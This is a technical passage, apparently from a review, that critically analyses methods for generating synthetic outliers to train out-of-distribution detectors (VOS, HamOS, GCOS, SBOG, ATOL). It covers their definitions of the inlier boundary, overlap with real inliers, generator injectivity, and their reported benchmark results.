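Suppose a single feature follows a Gaussian, and we treat every value more than three standard deviations from the mean as outside the training distribution. About 0.27% of draws from the Gaussian still fall there, or about 135 in 50,000. A stricter cutoff lowers this share but never to zero, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere.

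Much more than 0.27% of the generated outliers can be inliers, depending on how the builder samples the region. Suppose the real feature follows the Gaussian but never goes beyond four standard deviations, and the builder spreads outliers evenly between three and five on each side. Half of the generated points are then inliers, although only about 0.26% of inliers lie beyond three standard deviations.

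Contamination can even reach 100% if the builder samples from the fitted Gaussian and keeps the unlikely draws, as VOS does. If the fit is perfect, every draw the builder keeps is a rare but genuine sample from the inlier feature distribution. The method produces real outliers only where the Gaussian wrongly assigns some probability to features that have none under the training distribution.

In high-dimensional spaces, a cutoff at three standard deviations is useless because almost every draw lies far beyond it. More recent methods therefore set the edge by a percentile of the inliers' scores or by comparison with a reference point.

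### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo synthesis

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for outliers between the classes. Their method, HamOS, adds a small network to the classifier that maps each image to a point on the surface of a sphere, in 128 dimensions for CIFAR images. It scores a point z by its distance to the k-th nearest stored training feature of a class, averaged over two neighbouring classes u and v:

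P(z) = ½ · [ d_k(z, u) + d_k(z, v) ]

For CIFAR images, k is 200 and the method stores 1,000 features per class. A higher P means a more outlying point.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws points in proportion to P by treating z as a ball rolling over a landscape of height U(z) = −log P(z). Each round gives the ball a random push q, follows its motion for a few small steps and accepts or rejects the final position by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with the ball's total energy H in place of the detector's score:

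H = U(z) + |q|²/2

Exact motion would leave H unchanged, so the method would accept every move. In practice, the steps introduce small errors, so the method occasionally rejects a move. The ball can travel some distance in a round, so successive points differ more than in a chain that only adds random noise.

The sampling works as follows:

1. Start at the midpoint between the centres of two neighbouring classes, moved onto the sphere.
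2. Give the point a random push and follow it for three steps of size 0.1.
3. Accept the new position if it passes both the energy rule and a check on its inlier probability.
4. Repeat for five rounds and collect the positions.

Each class is paired with its four nearest neighbours, which gives up to 20 outliers per class for every training batch.

The check in step 3 defines the edge. A new position passes only if its estimated inlier probability is less than e^0.1 (about 1.105) times that of the midpoint. But the procedure doesn't test whether the midpoint is itself an outlier. If two classes have no gap between them, the midpoint may be an inlier, and so may the points accepted around it.

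The paper also gives two formulas for the inlier probability: a density estimate for each class, and that estimate divided by the sum of the estimates for all classes. With the second formula, a point midway between two overlapping classes would get about one half, no matter how many inliers surround it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is guaranteed only to visit points in proportion to P if the chain runs long enough. Li and Zhang stop after five rounds and do not aim for convergence. Even a converged chain could produce inliers, because P is positive even in the middle of a class.

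On CIFAR-10, HamOS had an average FPR95 of 10.5% over five outlier sets, compared with 14.4% for NPOS and 42.4% for VOS. The paper's headline improvement of 27% is the relative reduction from NPOS, and the absolute reduction is 3.9 percentage points.

Comparing HamOS with CIDER isolates the effect of the outliers better, because HamOS uses CIDER's training loss and adds synthetic outliers. The outliers lowered FPR95 from 16.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, from 49.6% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 46.3% to 44.6% on ImageNet-1k.

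### A shell between two percentiles

Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, GCOS, moves away from the centre of a class in directions where its features hardly vary. It scores a point by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

S(z) = Σ [ (z − μ) · v_i ]² / λ_i

where μ is the class mean, the v_i are perpendicular directions and λ_i is the variance of the features along v_i. During training, the method repeats these steps for each class:

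1. Sort the directions by variance, set aside the leading ones that together explain 90% of it, and keep the rest.
2. Compute S for held-out inliers and find the 95th and 99th percentiles.
3. Choose one of the low-variance directions v, or an average of several, and search for the distances α at which μ + αv reaches each percentile.
4. Draw α at random between the two distances, choose a random sign and use μ ± αv as an outlier.

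The edge is a shell between two percentiles of the inliers' scores. About 4% of held-out inliers fall inside the shell and another 1% fall beyond it.

The overlap may be much smaller than this suggests. If a class had 128 independent Gaussian features, the 95th and 99th percentiles of its squared Mahalanobis distance would be about 155 and 168. A point that deviates in only one direction would have to be 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean to reach those values. Inliers reach them through modest deviations in all 128 directions, and the chance that an inlier deviates by 12.5 standard deviations in a given direction is about 10⁻³⁵.

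The overlap is still not zero. A Gaussian's density depends only on S, so the density at the generated outlier is the same as at an inlier with the same S. Real features also may not be Gaussian, and then the tiny probability no longer follows.

The percentiles come from *conformal prediction*, a technique with a real statistical guarantee. It compares a new input's score with the scores of n held-out inliers and computes

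p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (1 + n)

If the held-out and new inliers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a test that flags inputs with p-values of at most 5% will flag at most 5% of inliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki do not claim this guarantee for their synthetic outliers, because the network keeps changing in response to them. They restore it only for a separate test after training, which uses a fixed network and fresh held-out images.

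Even there, the guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test catches outliers. When the outliers were dog breeds missing from training, one version of this test had an AUROC of 2.4%, so it almost always ranked new breeds as less outlying than familiar ones. Karzanov and Detyniecki suspect there were too few held-out images. The split that left 600 held-out images per class in another dataset would leave about 14 per breed. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/15, or 6.7%, so a test at the 5% level could never flag anything.

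The main results use the classifier's ordinary confidence scores instead. The table gives AUROC in percent and includes NCIS, a successor to DREAM-OOD.

| Outliers | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs | VOS | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits in new colours | 99.50 | 92.90 | 94.71 | 96.72 |
| New dog breeds | 99.55 | 97.39 | 99.25 | 99.35 |
| Defective industrial products | 95.61 | 98.71 | 80.37 | 96.50 |
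| Other eye diseases | 79.23 | 76.60 | 70.52 | 75.29 |
| Average | 93.47 | 91.40 | 86.21 | 91.97 |

GCOS no longer beats NCIS when results are averaged over five runs, which gives a better estimate. For new dog breeds, its FPR95 was 0% in the main result but averaged 24% over the five runs. GCOS still beats VOS on average, but most of that lead comes from the industrial products. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and more distant outliers, the two methods tied at an average AUROC of 90.77%.

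### Sinkhorn energy

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, define the edge with optimal transport, the theory of moving probability from one place to another at the lowest cost. Their method, SBOG, gives a point z the energy

E(z) = −ε · log[ (1/n) · Σ exp(−d(z, z_i) / ε) ]

where the z_i are n stored training features, d is a distance and ε controls the smoothing. The energy is the cost of moving probability to z from the training features, plus a penalty for relying on only a few of them. It is low when many training features lie nearby.

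In Sun and Liu's experiments, the energy is equivalent to a density estimate, although they present it as more general, and for some distances it is. They use cosine distance between features scaled to length 1, which equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so each term in the sum is a Gaussian centered on a training feature. An energy cutoff is therefore a cutoff on estimated density, and any advantage over other density estimates must come from different settings, such as the width of the Gaussians.

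For images, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the energy of each stored training feature, with 1,000 per class, and set the edge at the 95th percentile.
2. Choose the training features with the highest energies as anchors.
3. Make 256 noisy copies of a random anchor and scale them back to length 1.
4. Discard copies whose energy is below the edge or that are too far from the feature vector for the class name.
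5. Keep the remaining copy with the highest energy, and decode it into an image with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.

By definition, about 50 of the 1,000 training features in each class lie at or past the edge. The share of new inliers past it is probably higher, because each training feature is one of its own neighbours, which lowers its energy. The anchors are high-energy training features, so without the added noise the method could return training examples as outliers.

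Step 4 conflicts with defining outliers by label. Sun and Liu want each outlier to stay close to its class, and they call drift towards a different class contamination. With this filter, the share of candidates whose nearest training feature belonged to the intended class rose from 38% to 82%. But if a decoded image still shows an object of the intended class, it is an inlier by label, and outlier exposure then trains the classifier to be unsure about it.

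The paper proves two results about the effect of a finite sample. Let K be the smallest average inside the logarithm for any candidate, computed with the true distribution, and let Δ be the smallest gap between a candidate's true energy and the edge τ. For a fixed list of m candidates, a sample of

n ≥ max{ 2/K², 8ε²/(K²Δ²) } · log(2m/δ)

puts every candidate on the same side of τ as unlimited data would, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 256 candidates and 95% confidence, 1,000 features can satisfy this only if K is at least 0.136. If K is 0.01, the formula requires at least 185,000.

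The other result bounds how far SBOG's outliers can differ from those it would generate using energies computed from the true distribution. Neither result limits overlap with the inliers, and Sun and Liu note that their consistency result does not show that the edge agrees with an independently defined boundary. Even with unlimited data, 5% of inliers would lie beyond the edge, so matching the ideal rule perfectly would not give a zero-inlier space.

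They also tested the method on artificial time series. The target was a band where the log-ratio of two known densities, one for a random process and one for a slightly altered version of it, was just above zero. SBOG put 63% of its outliers in the band, compared with 31% for an ordinary density estimate and 23% for random sampling. Both densities are positive throughout the band, so even if every outlier had landed there, each could still have come from the original process.

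On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SBOG had an average FPR95 of 15.3%, compared with 38.8% for DREAM-OOD and 49.0% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, its average was 12.4%, slightly worse than the 10.7% reported for another method, BOOD.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. For VOS on ImageNet-100, Karzanov and Detyniecki report an FPR95 of 28.4%, while Sun and Liu report 49.0%. This gap is larger than most differences between methods within either paper. Both teams used the same type of network and the same four sources of outliers, but Karzanov and Detyniecki started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet-1k.

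### How much do mistaken outliers matter?

Zheng and colleagues call a generated outlier *mistaken* if it shows an object from a training class, such as a horse when the training set is CIFAR-10. To measure the harm, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure and mixed real inliers into the real outliers. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with no inliers to 64.2% when inliers made up 75% of the mixture.

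They also blame mistaken outliers for the poor results of earlier generators on ImageNet, where FPR95 ranged from 72.5% to 85.5%. This evidence is weaker because ImageNet also has more classes and more varied images, which make generation harder in other ways.

One can defend edge outliers on the ground that training tolerates some overlap. A test uses each supposed outlier to judge a detector, whereas a classifier in training sees the inliers too, with their correct labels. Suppose the outliers are r times as dense as the inliers at some inlier x, and the label of x is certain. Minimising the outlier exposure loss then gives the correct class a probability of

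(1 + λr/k) / (1 + λr)

where k is the number of classes and λ the weight on the outlier term. If a share c of the outliers are ordinary inliers, r equals c. With λ = 0.5 and 100 classes, contamination of 10% lowers the ideal confidence on inliers from 100% to 95%, and contamination of 75% lowers it to 73%. Genuine outliers still get 1%, so the ideal classifier separates the two groups perfectly in both cases.

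The real classifier did much worse than this at 75%. A network trained on limited data may not average the conflicting targets so accurately, and a mixture with more inliers may contain fewer genuine outliers to learn from. Linear interpolation between the two measurements suggests that 1% contamination would raise FPR95 by about 0.4 points, but the true curve could be steeper or flatter near zero.

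Sun and Liu's time-series experiments give some support to the defence. They varied the percentile that sets the edge and measured F1, which combines the share of real anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Percentile that sets the edge | 50th | 70th | 90th | 95th | 98th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.387 | 0.409 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 0.422 | 0.384 |

An edge at the median, with about half the inliers past it, did as well as one at the 99th percentile, so a stricter edge is not always better for training. The method always keeps the candidate with the highest energy, which may lie well past the edge, so this result doesn't mean that half the outliers could have been inliers. At the 99th percentile, the method found no acceptable outlier for 5.5% of the training features.

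Inliers mistakenly generated as edge outliers are among the rarest, unlike the random inliers that Zheng and colleagues mixed in. Suppose 10% of the generated outliers are actually inliers, all from the rarest 0.27% of the training distribution. For those inliers, r is 0.1/0.0027, or about 37. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the ideal confidence on them is about 15%, close to the 10% for genuine outliers.

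FPR95 would hardly change as a result of this damage, because its threshold already allows the detector to reject 5% of inliers. The same is true of the GCOS shell, since a detector could reject everything in the shell and beyond and still accept 95% of inliers. For a medical classifier, however, the rejected inputs might be unusual but genuine cases of the diseases it was trained to recognise.

### Features and images

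If inlier features have probability zero in some region of feature space, the images that map to that region also have probability zero under the training distribution, even though a gap in feature space is not the same as a gap between images. Zheng and colleagues use this implication when they call an outlier reliable if its features lie outside the support of the inlier features.

The reverse does not hold, because a network's encoder, which computes the features, can map an inlier and an outlier to the same point. An encoder that computed only average brightness would give a photograph of a horse and a plain grey square the same feature if their average brightness matched. The encoder in Sun and Liu's time-series experiments reduces each window of sensor readings to four numbers, so very different windows can get the same features. A detector that uses only the features cannot separate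 such pairs, however well the training outliers trace the edge.

Training also moves the edge, because each update to the encoder changes the features of every image. A gap that exists in one round of training may close in the next, so GCOS recomputes its percentiles in every pass through the data.

Decoding a feature into an image adds another source of error, because the encoder may not map the image back to the point it came from. Given a point just outside the features for golden retrievers, a diffusion model may draw an ordinary golden retriever, which is an inlier. A builder can re-encode the image and discard it if its features fall among those of the inliers. That check relies on the same estimate of where the inlier features end, and it also removes some outliers, since an outlier can share its features with an inlier.

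## Separating inliers and outliers in a generator's latent space

VOS, GCOS and SBOG all depend on an estimate of where the real inliers end. ATOL (Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning), a method by Zheng and colleagues, generates artificial inliers as well as artificial outliers. The builder chooses both distributions and so can try to keep them apart, much like an experimenter who wrote the program that generated the training data.

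The artificial images do not have to look like the real ones. A classifier learns to tell the two artificial groups apart alongside its ordinary task, and an extra loss pulls the features of the artificial inliers towards those of the real inliers. This is meant to place the artificial outliers outside the real inliers in feature space too.

### How ATOL builds the two groups

The construction starts in the latent space of a generator G. For a training set with k classes, ATOL uses a fixed mixture of k Gaussians with density

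M(z) = (1/k) · Σ N(z; μ_i, σ²I)

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, every coordinate of every centre μ_i is either 5 or −5, chosen at random, and the standard deviation in the released code is 0.1. None of these numbers comes from the real images. A threshold τ then divides the latent space:

- An artificial inlier comes from a draw from the mixture with M(z) > τ. Its label is the number of the Gaussian that produced it.
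- An artificial outlier comes from a uniform draw from a box with M(z) ≤ τ.

This is rejection sampling with a known rule, so no latent point can belong to both regions. The method continues as follows:

1. Take a generator, such as a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and train it further with a penalty that encourages it to preserve distances.
2. Pass latent points from both regions through the generator.
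3. Train the classifier on real images and both artificial groups, using the loss

E[ ℓ_CE(real) ] + E[ ℓ_CE(artificial inliers) ] + λ · E[ ℓ_OE(artificial outliers) ] + α · E[ ℓ_align ]

ℓ_CE is the ordinary classification loss, ℓ_OE the outlier exposure loss and ℓ_align the alignment loss. The artificial labels are arbitrary, so the third Gaussian may carry the label "bird" even if none of its images shows a bird.

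Condition 1 of the paper requires the two artificial groups to have disjoint supports *as images*. Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility results for disjoint supports do not rule out learning this artificial task, because they apply to learners trained only on inliers, and this classifier trains on labelled examples of both groups.

### A boundary without a gap

The two latent regions have no points in common, but they share a boundary. Points with M(z) = τ belong to the outlier region, and inlier points lie arbitrarily close to them. If the box contains points with M(z) = τ, the closed supports of the two latent distributions both include them.

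When inlier and outlier regions touch in latent space, a continuous generator leaves no gap between their images. If the output changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, two images that are D apart must come from latent points at least D/L apart. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) makes the related point that a continuous generator must connect the outputs of neighbouring latent points, so it can produce well-separated families of outputs with little in between only if its output changes sharply over a short latent distance.

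Two density thresholds would keep inliers and outliers apart. For a single one-dimensional standard Gaussian, we could define inliers as points where the density is above 0.054, which are within 2 of the centre, and outliers as points where it is below 0.0175, which are more than 2.5 from the centre. Discarding the points in between leaves a gap of 0.5 on each side.

With ATOL's settings, the contact hardly matters, because inliers occupy almost none of a latent space with dozens of dimensions. If the space has 64 dimensions and the box runs from −8 to 8 in each, a typical artificial inlier is about 0.8 from the centre of its Gaussian, while a typical artificial outlier is about 54 from that centre. Fewer than one in 10^95 uniform draws from the box would land within a distance of 1 of any of the ten centres.

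The separation may be even wider in the CIFAR-10 command that Zheng and colleagues released with their code. The command sets the box's "space size" to 4. If this is the half-width, the box runs from −4 to 4, the Gaussians centred at 5 and −5 lie outside it, and the threshold discards nothing.

### Two latent points with the same image

Disjoint latent regions do not guarantee disjoint images. If G maps a latent inlier and a latent outlier to the same picture, that picture belongs to both groups. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they introduced the distance penalty to prevent it. For random pairs of latent points, the penalty is meant to be the negative correlation between two distances:

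ℓ_reg = −corr( ‖z₁ − z₂‖, ‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ )

The printed formula divides by the average of each distance after subtracting its mean. That average is always zero, so the paper presumably left out the squares.

A high correlation still allows collisions. Suppose latent points and images are single numbers, the latent inliers are 0 and 1, and the latent outliers are 2 and 10. If the generator maps 0 to 0, 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 10, the outlier 2 produces the same image as the inlier 1.

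| Pair of latent points | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 10 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Image distance | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.99, but the inlier at 1 and the outlier at 2 produce the same image. With more points, this collision would affect the penalty even less, because the penalty averages over all pairs.

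The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. The formula draws both latent points uniformly from the box, and such points almost never land in the inlier region. The penalty therefore hardly ever compares an artificial inlier with an artificial outlier, which is the only comparison that matters for Condition 1. It also hardly ever compares near neighbours, because distances between random points in the 64-dimensional box average about 52, with a standard deviation of only 4. The penalty can still help if the generator behaves the same way near the Gaussians as elsewhere, but nothing guarantees that.

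A perfect correlation between latent distance and image distance would rule out overlap if it also held for pairs with one point in each region. Image distance would then be a linear function of latent distance, and for a continuous generator the constant term must be zero, since nearby latent points have nearby images. The generator would multiply every distance by the same positive factor, so no two latent points could produce the same image. However, a map that scales all distances equally throughout a box must be affine. Every image would be a fixed picture plus a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which is a severe restriction on a generator.

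### What would keep the images apart

A generator is *injective* if it never maps two different latent points to the same image. Such a generator keeps the artificial groups disjoint. If it is also continuous, and the two closed, bounded latent regions have a gap between them, then their images have a gap between them too. Injectivity alone doesn't determine how large that gap is. For example, the map z³ is injective on the real line, but it sends 0 and 0.01 to outputs only 0.000001 apart.

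A lower bound on contraction gives a definite figure. Suppose that for some a > 0,

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≥ a · ‖z − z′‖

for every latent inlier z and latent outlier z′. A latent gap of m then leaves an image gap of at least a·m. The bound only has to hold for pairs with one point from each region, because two inliers with the same image do no harm.

Images are usually stored with each value rounded to one of 256 levels, so the gap between inlier and outlier images must also be too large for rounding to close. For images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, rounding can bring two images closer together by up to 0.217. With a latent gap of 0.5, *a* would have to be at least 0.44 to guarantee that an inlier and an outlier don't round to the same image.

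In *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study encoders that map different data points to the same code. They call a map *(δ, ε)-separated* if any two points at least δ apart have outputs more than ε times as far apart as the points are. They prove that a continuous map on a compact set is injective exactly when, for every δ > 0, it is (δ, ε)-separated for some ε > 0. The definition also applies to generators, and ATOL would need its generator to be separated for only one δ, the size of the latent gap.

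The training penalty applies only to pairs that violate the condition, and it grows with the logarithm of the violation. Pairs that satisfy the condition therefore cannot compensate for a collision. In the four-point example, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the pair 1 and 2 would make the penalty infinite, although the correlation is 0.99.

A penalty of zero on a sample would not prove that the map is injective. Zhan and colleagues point out that an encoder will almost always give different codes to the points of a finite sample, even when the points' neighbourhoods overlap after encoding. They trained ordinary autoencoders of three sizes on 20 points from a V-shaped curve, and the encoders mapped distant parts of the V to the same stretch of the code line.

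If a builder knew an upper limit on how fast the generator's output changes, they could check a grid of latent points and extend the results to the points between them. But even a grid with two values for each of 64 latent numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 points.

Checking the generator's derivatives also can't guarantee that different latent points give different outputs. The map from t to (cos t, sin t) preserves lengths over short distances, but it sends t = 0 and t = 2π to the same point. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that the map is a diffeomorphism (smooth, with a smooth inverse) when they prove their derivative test for distance bounds.

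### Generators that are injective by design

A network's architecture can guarantee that different inputs never produce the same output, which a penalty cannot do. In one common design, each block outputs z + g(z), where g is a network whose output changes by at most c times the change in its input, and c is below 1. The block then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, which is always above zero. But the lower bound weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, it allows ten blocks to shrink distances by a factor of up to 1,024.

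*Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) builds on blocks of this type and controls both expansion and contraction. Its network reversibly changes the latent coordinates before they enter a frozen decoder. The decoder could still turn two latent points into the same image, so for ATOL the bound would have to cover the whole mapping from latent point to image.

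An invertible network has as many outputs as inputs, but ATOL's generator turns a short vector into an image of 3,072 values. A simple fix is to pad the vector with zeros to length 3,072 and then apply an invertible network, which still maps different vectors to different images.

Invertibility does not always give a useful bound on distances. *An invertible generative model for forward and inverse problems* (2025) notes that its exact map may not be bi-Lipschitz, meaning it could stretch or shrink distances without limit, and suggests enforcing the bi-Lipschitz property through the architecture or an added penalty. Only the architecture would guarantee it, since training may not minimize the penalty everywhere.

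*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) argues that a generator is also one-to-one without an explicit constraint if, among other conditions, it has as many latent dimensions as there are underlying factors and the densities are regular. But nobody knows how many factors underlie CIFAR-10 photographs. ATOL also alters its generator after ordinary training, so the generator may no longer reproduce the distribution of the photographs.

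Many recent generators decode latent points randomly. Sun and Liu, for example, decode a latent point v by drawing an image from p(x | v). Two latent points can then produce the same image by chance, so separation requires that the image distributions decoded from inlier and outlier points have disjoint supports. Sun and Liu's definition of an outlier sampler is less strict than ATOL's requirement, since the sampler only has to put most of its probability outside the inlier region.

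Even a perfectly invertible generator cannot separate its outliers from *real* inliers. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, detect outliers with a continuous normalising flow, an invertible model that turns noise into images while preserving probability. They find that running the flow backwards maps outliers to highly atypical noise. If such a flow matched the training distribution exactly, the share of real inliers in any latent region would equal that region's probability under the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise, this probability is positive for every open region. Outliers decoded from unlikely noise would therefore still overlap with real inliers, though the amount of overlap could be calculated.

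### From artificial inliers to real ones

ATOL connects its artificial groups to real data through features. The artificial outliers are meant to be *reliable*, which Zheng and colleagues define as having features outside the support of the real inliers' features.

Condition 2 requires the features of real and artificial inliers to follow approximately the same distribution. Proposition 1 states that the artificial outliers are reliable if Conditions 1 and 2 hold and the classifier's loss on the artificial task approaches zero. In this loss, ℓ_OE measures the distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes, so its minimum is zero.

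The proof has two steps:

1. When the loss is near zero, the classifier gives confident predictions for artificial inliers and even ones for artificial outliers. Predictions depend only on features, so the two groups must have disjoint features.
2. By Condition 2, real inliers have the same features as artificial inliers. The artificial outliers' features therefore lie outside those of the real inliers as well.

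The paper cites a theorem by Fang and colleagues for the first step, but the direct argument above is enough. That argument also makes Condition 1 partly redundant, because the loss could not approach zero if the two groups had a substantial share of their images in common.

The first step is exact only when the loss is zero, which a classifier of this kind never reaches. With ten classes and an average loss of 0.01 on each artificial group, up to 2.7% of the artificial outliers could still receive a confidence above one half, and up to 1.4% of the artificial inliers could receive a confidence of one half or less.

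The second step has a larger gap, because two distributions can be almost the same and have very different supports. Suppose features are single numbers, all artificial inliers lie between 0 and 1, and all artificial outliers lie between 2 and 3. If 99% of the real inliers are spread like the artificial ones and the other 1% are spread between 2 and 3, Condition 2 holds to within one percentage point for any region. But no artificial outlier is reliable, because a real inlier could have the same features. An approximate match only limits the share of real inliers with features in the outliers' region, here to 1%.

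If the match and the separation were both exact, the artificial outliers would come from a zero-inlier space. But a finite sample can't confirm an exact match, for the same reason it can't rule out a rare second component in the training distribution.

The alignment loss does not measure the difference between the two distributions either. It compares each artificial inlier's feature vector with those of a batch of real images. If the inlier is labelled "cat", the loss falls as its vector becomes more similar to those of real cats than to those of other classes. All the artificial cats could gather in the middle of the real ones and still have a low loss. Unusual real cats would then have no artificial counterparts, and nothing in the alignment loss would keep them away from the artificial outliers.

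The ordinary classification loss partly fills this gap, because the classifier also trains on real cats and has to give them confident predictions. The reasoning in the first step of the proof therefore applies directly to real inliers and artificial outliers. If the losses on both were zero over the whole distributions, their features would be disjoint, and Condition 2 would not be needed. In practice the classifier trains on 50,000 real images, and a low loss on those is little evidence about inliers too rare to appear among them.

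A drawback of this design is that ATOL trains the classifier to accept the artificial inliers confidently, even though they usually don't depict anything in the training classes. The resulting detector is therefore likely to miss any outlier that resembles them.

### Results and ablations

ATOL did much better than earlier methods that trained on generated images. Zheng and colleagues report the following FPR95, averaged over six outlier sets for each CIFAR dataset and four for ImageNet. The detector's score is the classifier's largest output before conversion to probabilities.

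| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best generator-based rival | 26.68% | 70.73% | 72.50% |
| ATOL | 14.66% | 55.22% | 51.80% |

These 2023 results depend on the set-up. The same paper reports 31.6% for NPOS on CIFAR-10, while Li and Zhang later measured 14.4%. ATOL's settings were also chosen by how well it detected outliers in validation data, so the method was not entirely free of real outliers.

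The ablations removed one component at a time. The last row gives the same type of network and score without any artificial images.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ATOL | 14.54% | 55.06% |
| Without alignment | 22.29% | 74.20% |
| Without the distance penalty | 41.13% | 82.80% |
| Without the latent threshold | 87.64% | 92.90% |
| No artificial images | 33.5% | 71.3% |

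Random variation between runs is too small to explain these differences. Four runs of the complete method on CIFAR-10 ranged from 12.5% to 14.7%. The results listed for a fifth run match those for a different generator on every test set, which looks like a copying error.

Removing the threshold from the construction as described should have changed almost nothing, because uniform draws practically never land near the Gaussians. Yet the detector scored 87.64% without it, close to the 95% expected from random guessing. The overlap must therefore have been far larger than the threshold normally prevents, so the result is weaker evidence that disjointness is essential than it appears. The paper says that the two latent distributions "may overlap" in this version but doesn't specify how they were drawn. Both groups may have come from the same distribution, in which case the classifier would have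 been learning contradictory targets for the same images.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the size of the box on CIFAR-10, and the results support this reading. At size 4, the Gaussians lie outside the box whether size means width or half-width, and FPR95 was 13.96%. At size 32, they lie inside it, and FPR95 was 14.02%. The threshold has nothing to discard in the first case and almost nothing in the second. So the result at 87.64% is evidence that heavy overlap ruins training, but it doesn't show whether zero overlap is better than, for example, 1%.

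Removing the distance penalty made ATOL worse than using no artificial images at all. Collisions are a plausible cause, since most points in the box are probably far from the latent points on which the GAN was trained, and a generator may produce similar pictures for many of them. But the penalty also changes the images' appearance and variety, and either could affect the result. One direct test would be to train a separate classifier on the two artificial groups and measure how often it confuses them, with and without the penalty. Another would be to replace the generator with an injective one.

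Proposition 1 needs alignment to apply to the real inliers, but on CIFAR-10, ATOL without alignment still beat the network trained with no artificial images. This fits the observation that the classification loss on real data partly does what alignment does. On CIFAR-100, leaving out alignment removed the whole benefit. No ablation keeps the artificial outliers and drops the artificial inliers, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the artificial inliers and how much from ordinary outlier exposure on strange images.

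Zheng and colleagues also tried other generators. One with random, untrained weights gave an FPR95 of 20.78% on CIFAR-10, still better than every competing method that used a trained GAN. Its images can hardly resemble CIFAR-10 photographs, so the method does not need realistic images to work. Realism does seem to help, since BigGAN, a more capable generator, lowered FPR95 to 8.61%. If accidental overlap with real inliers were the main limit on ATOL, we would expect BigGAN to do worse than the untrained generator, because a generator that produces convincing horses is more likely to produce one by mistake as an outlier.
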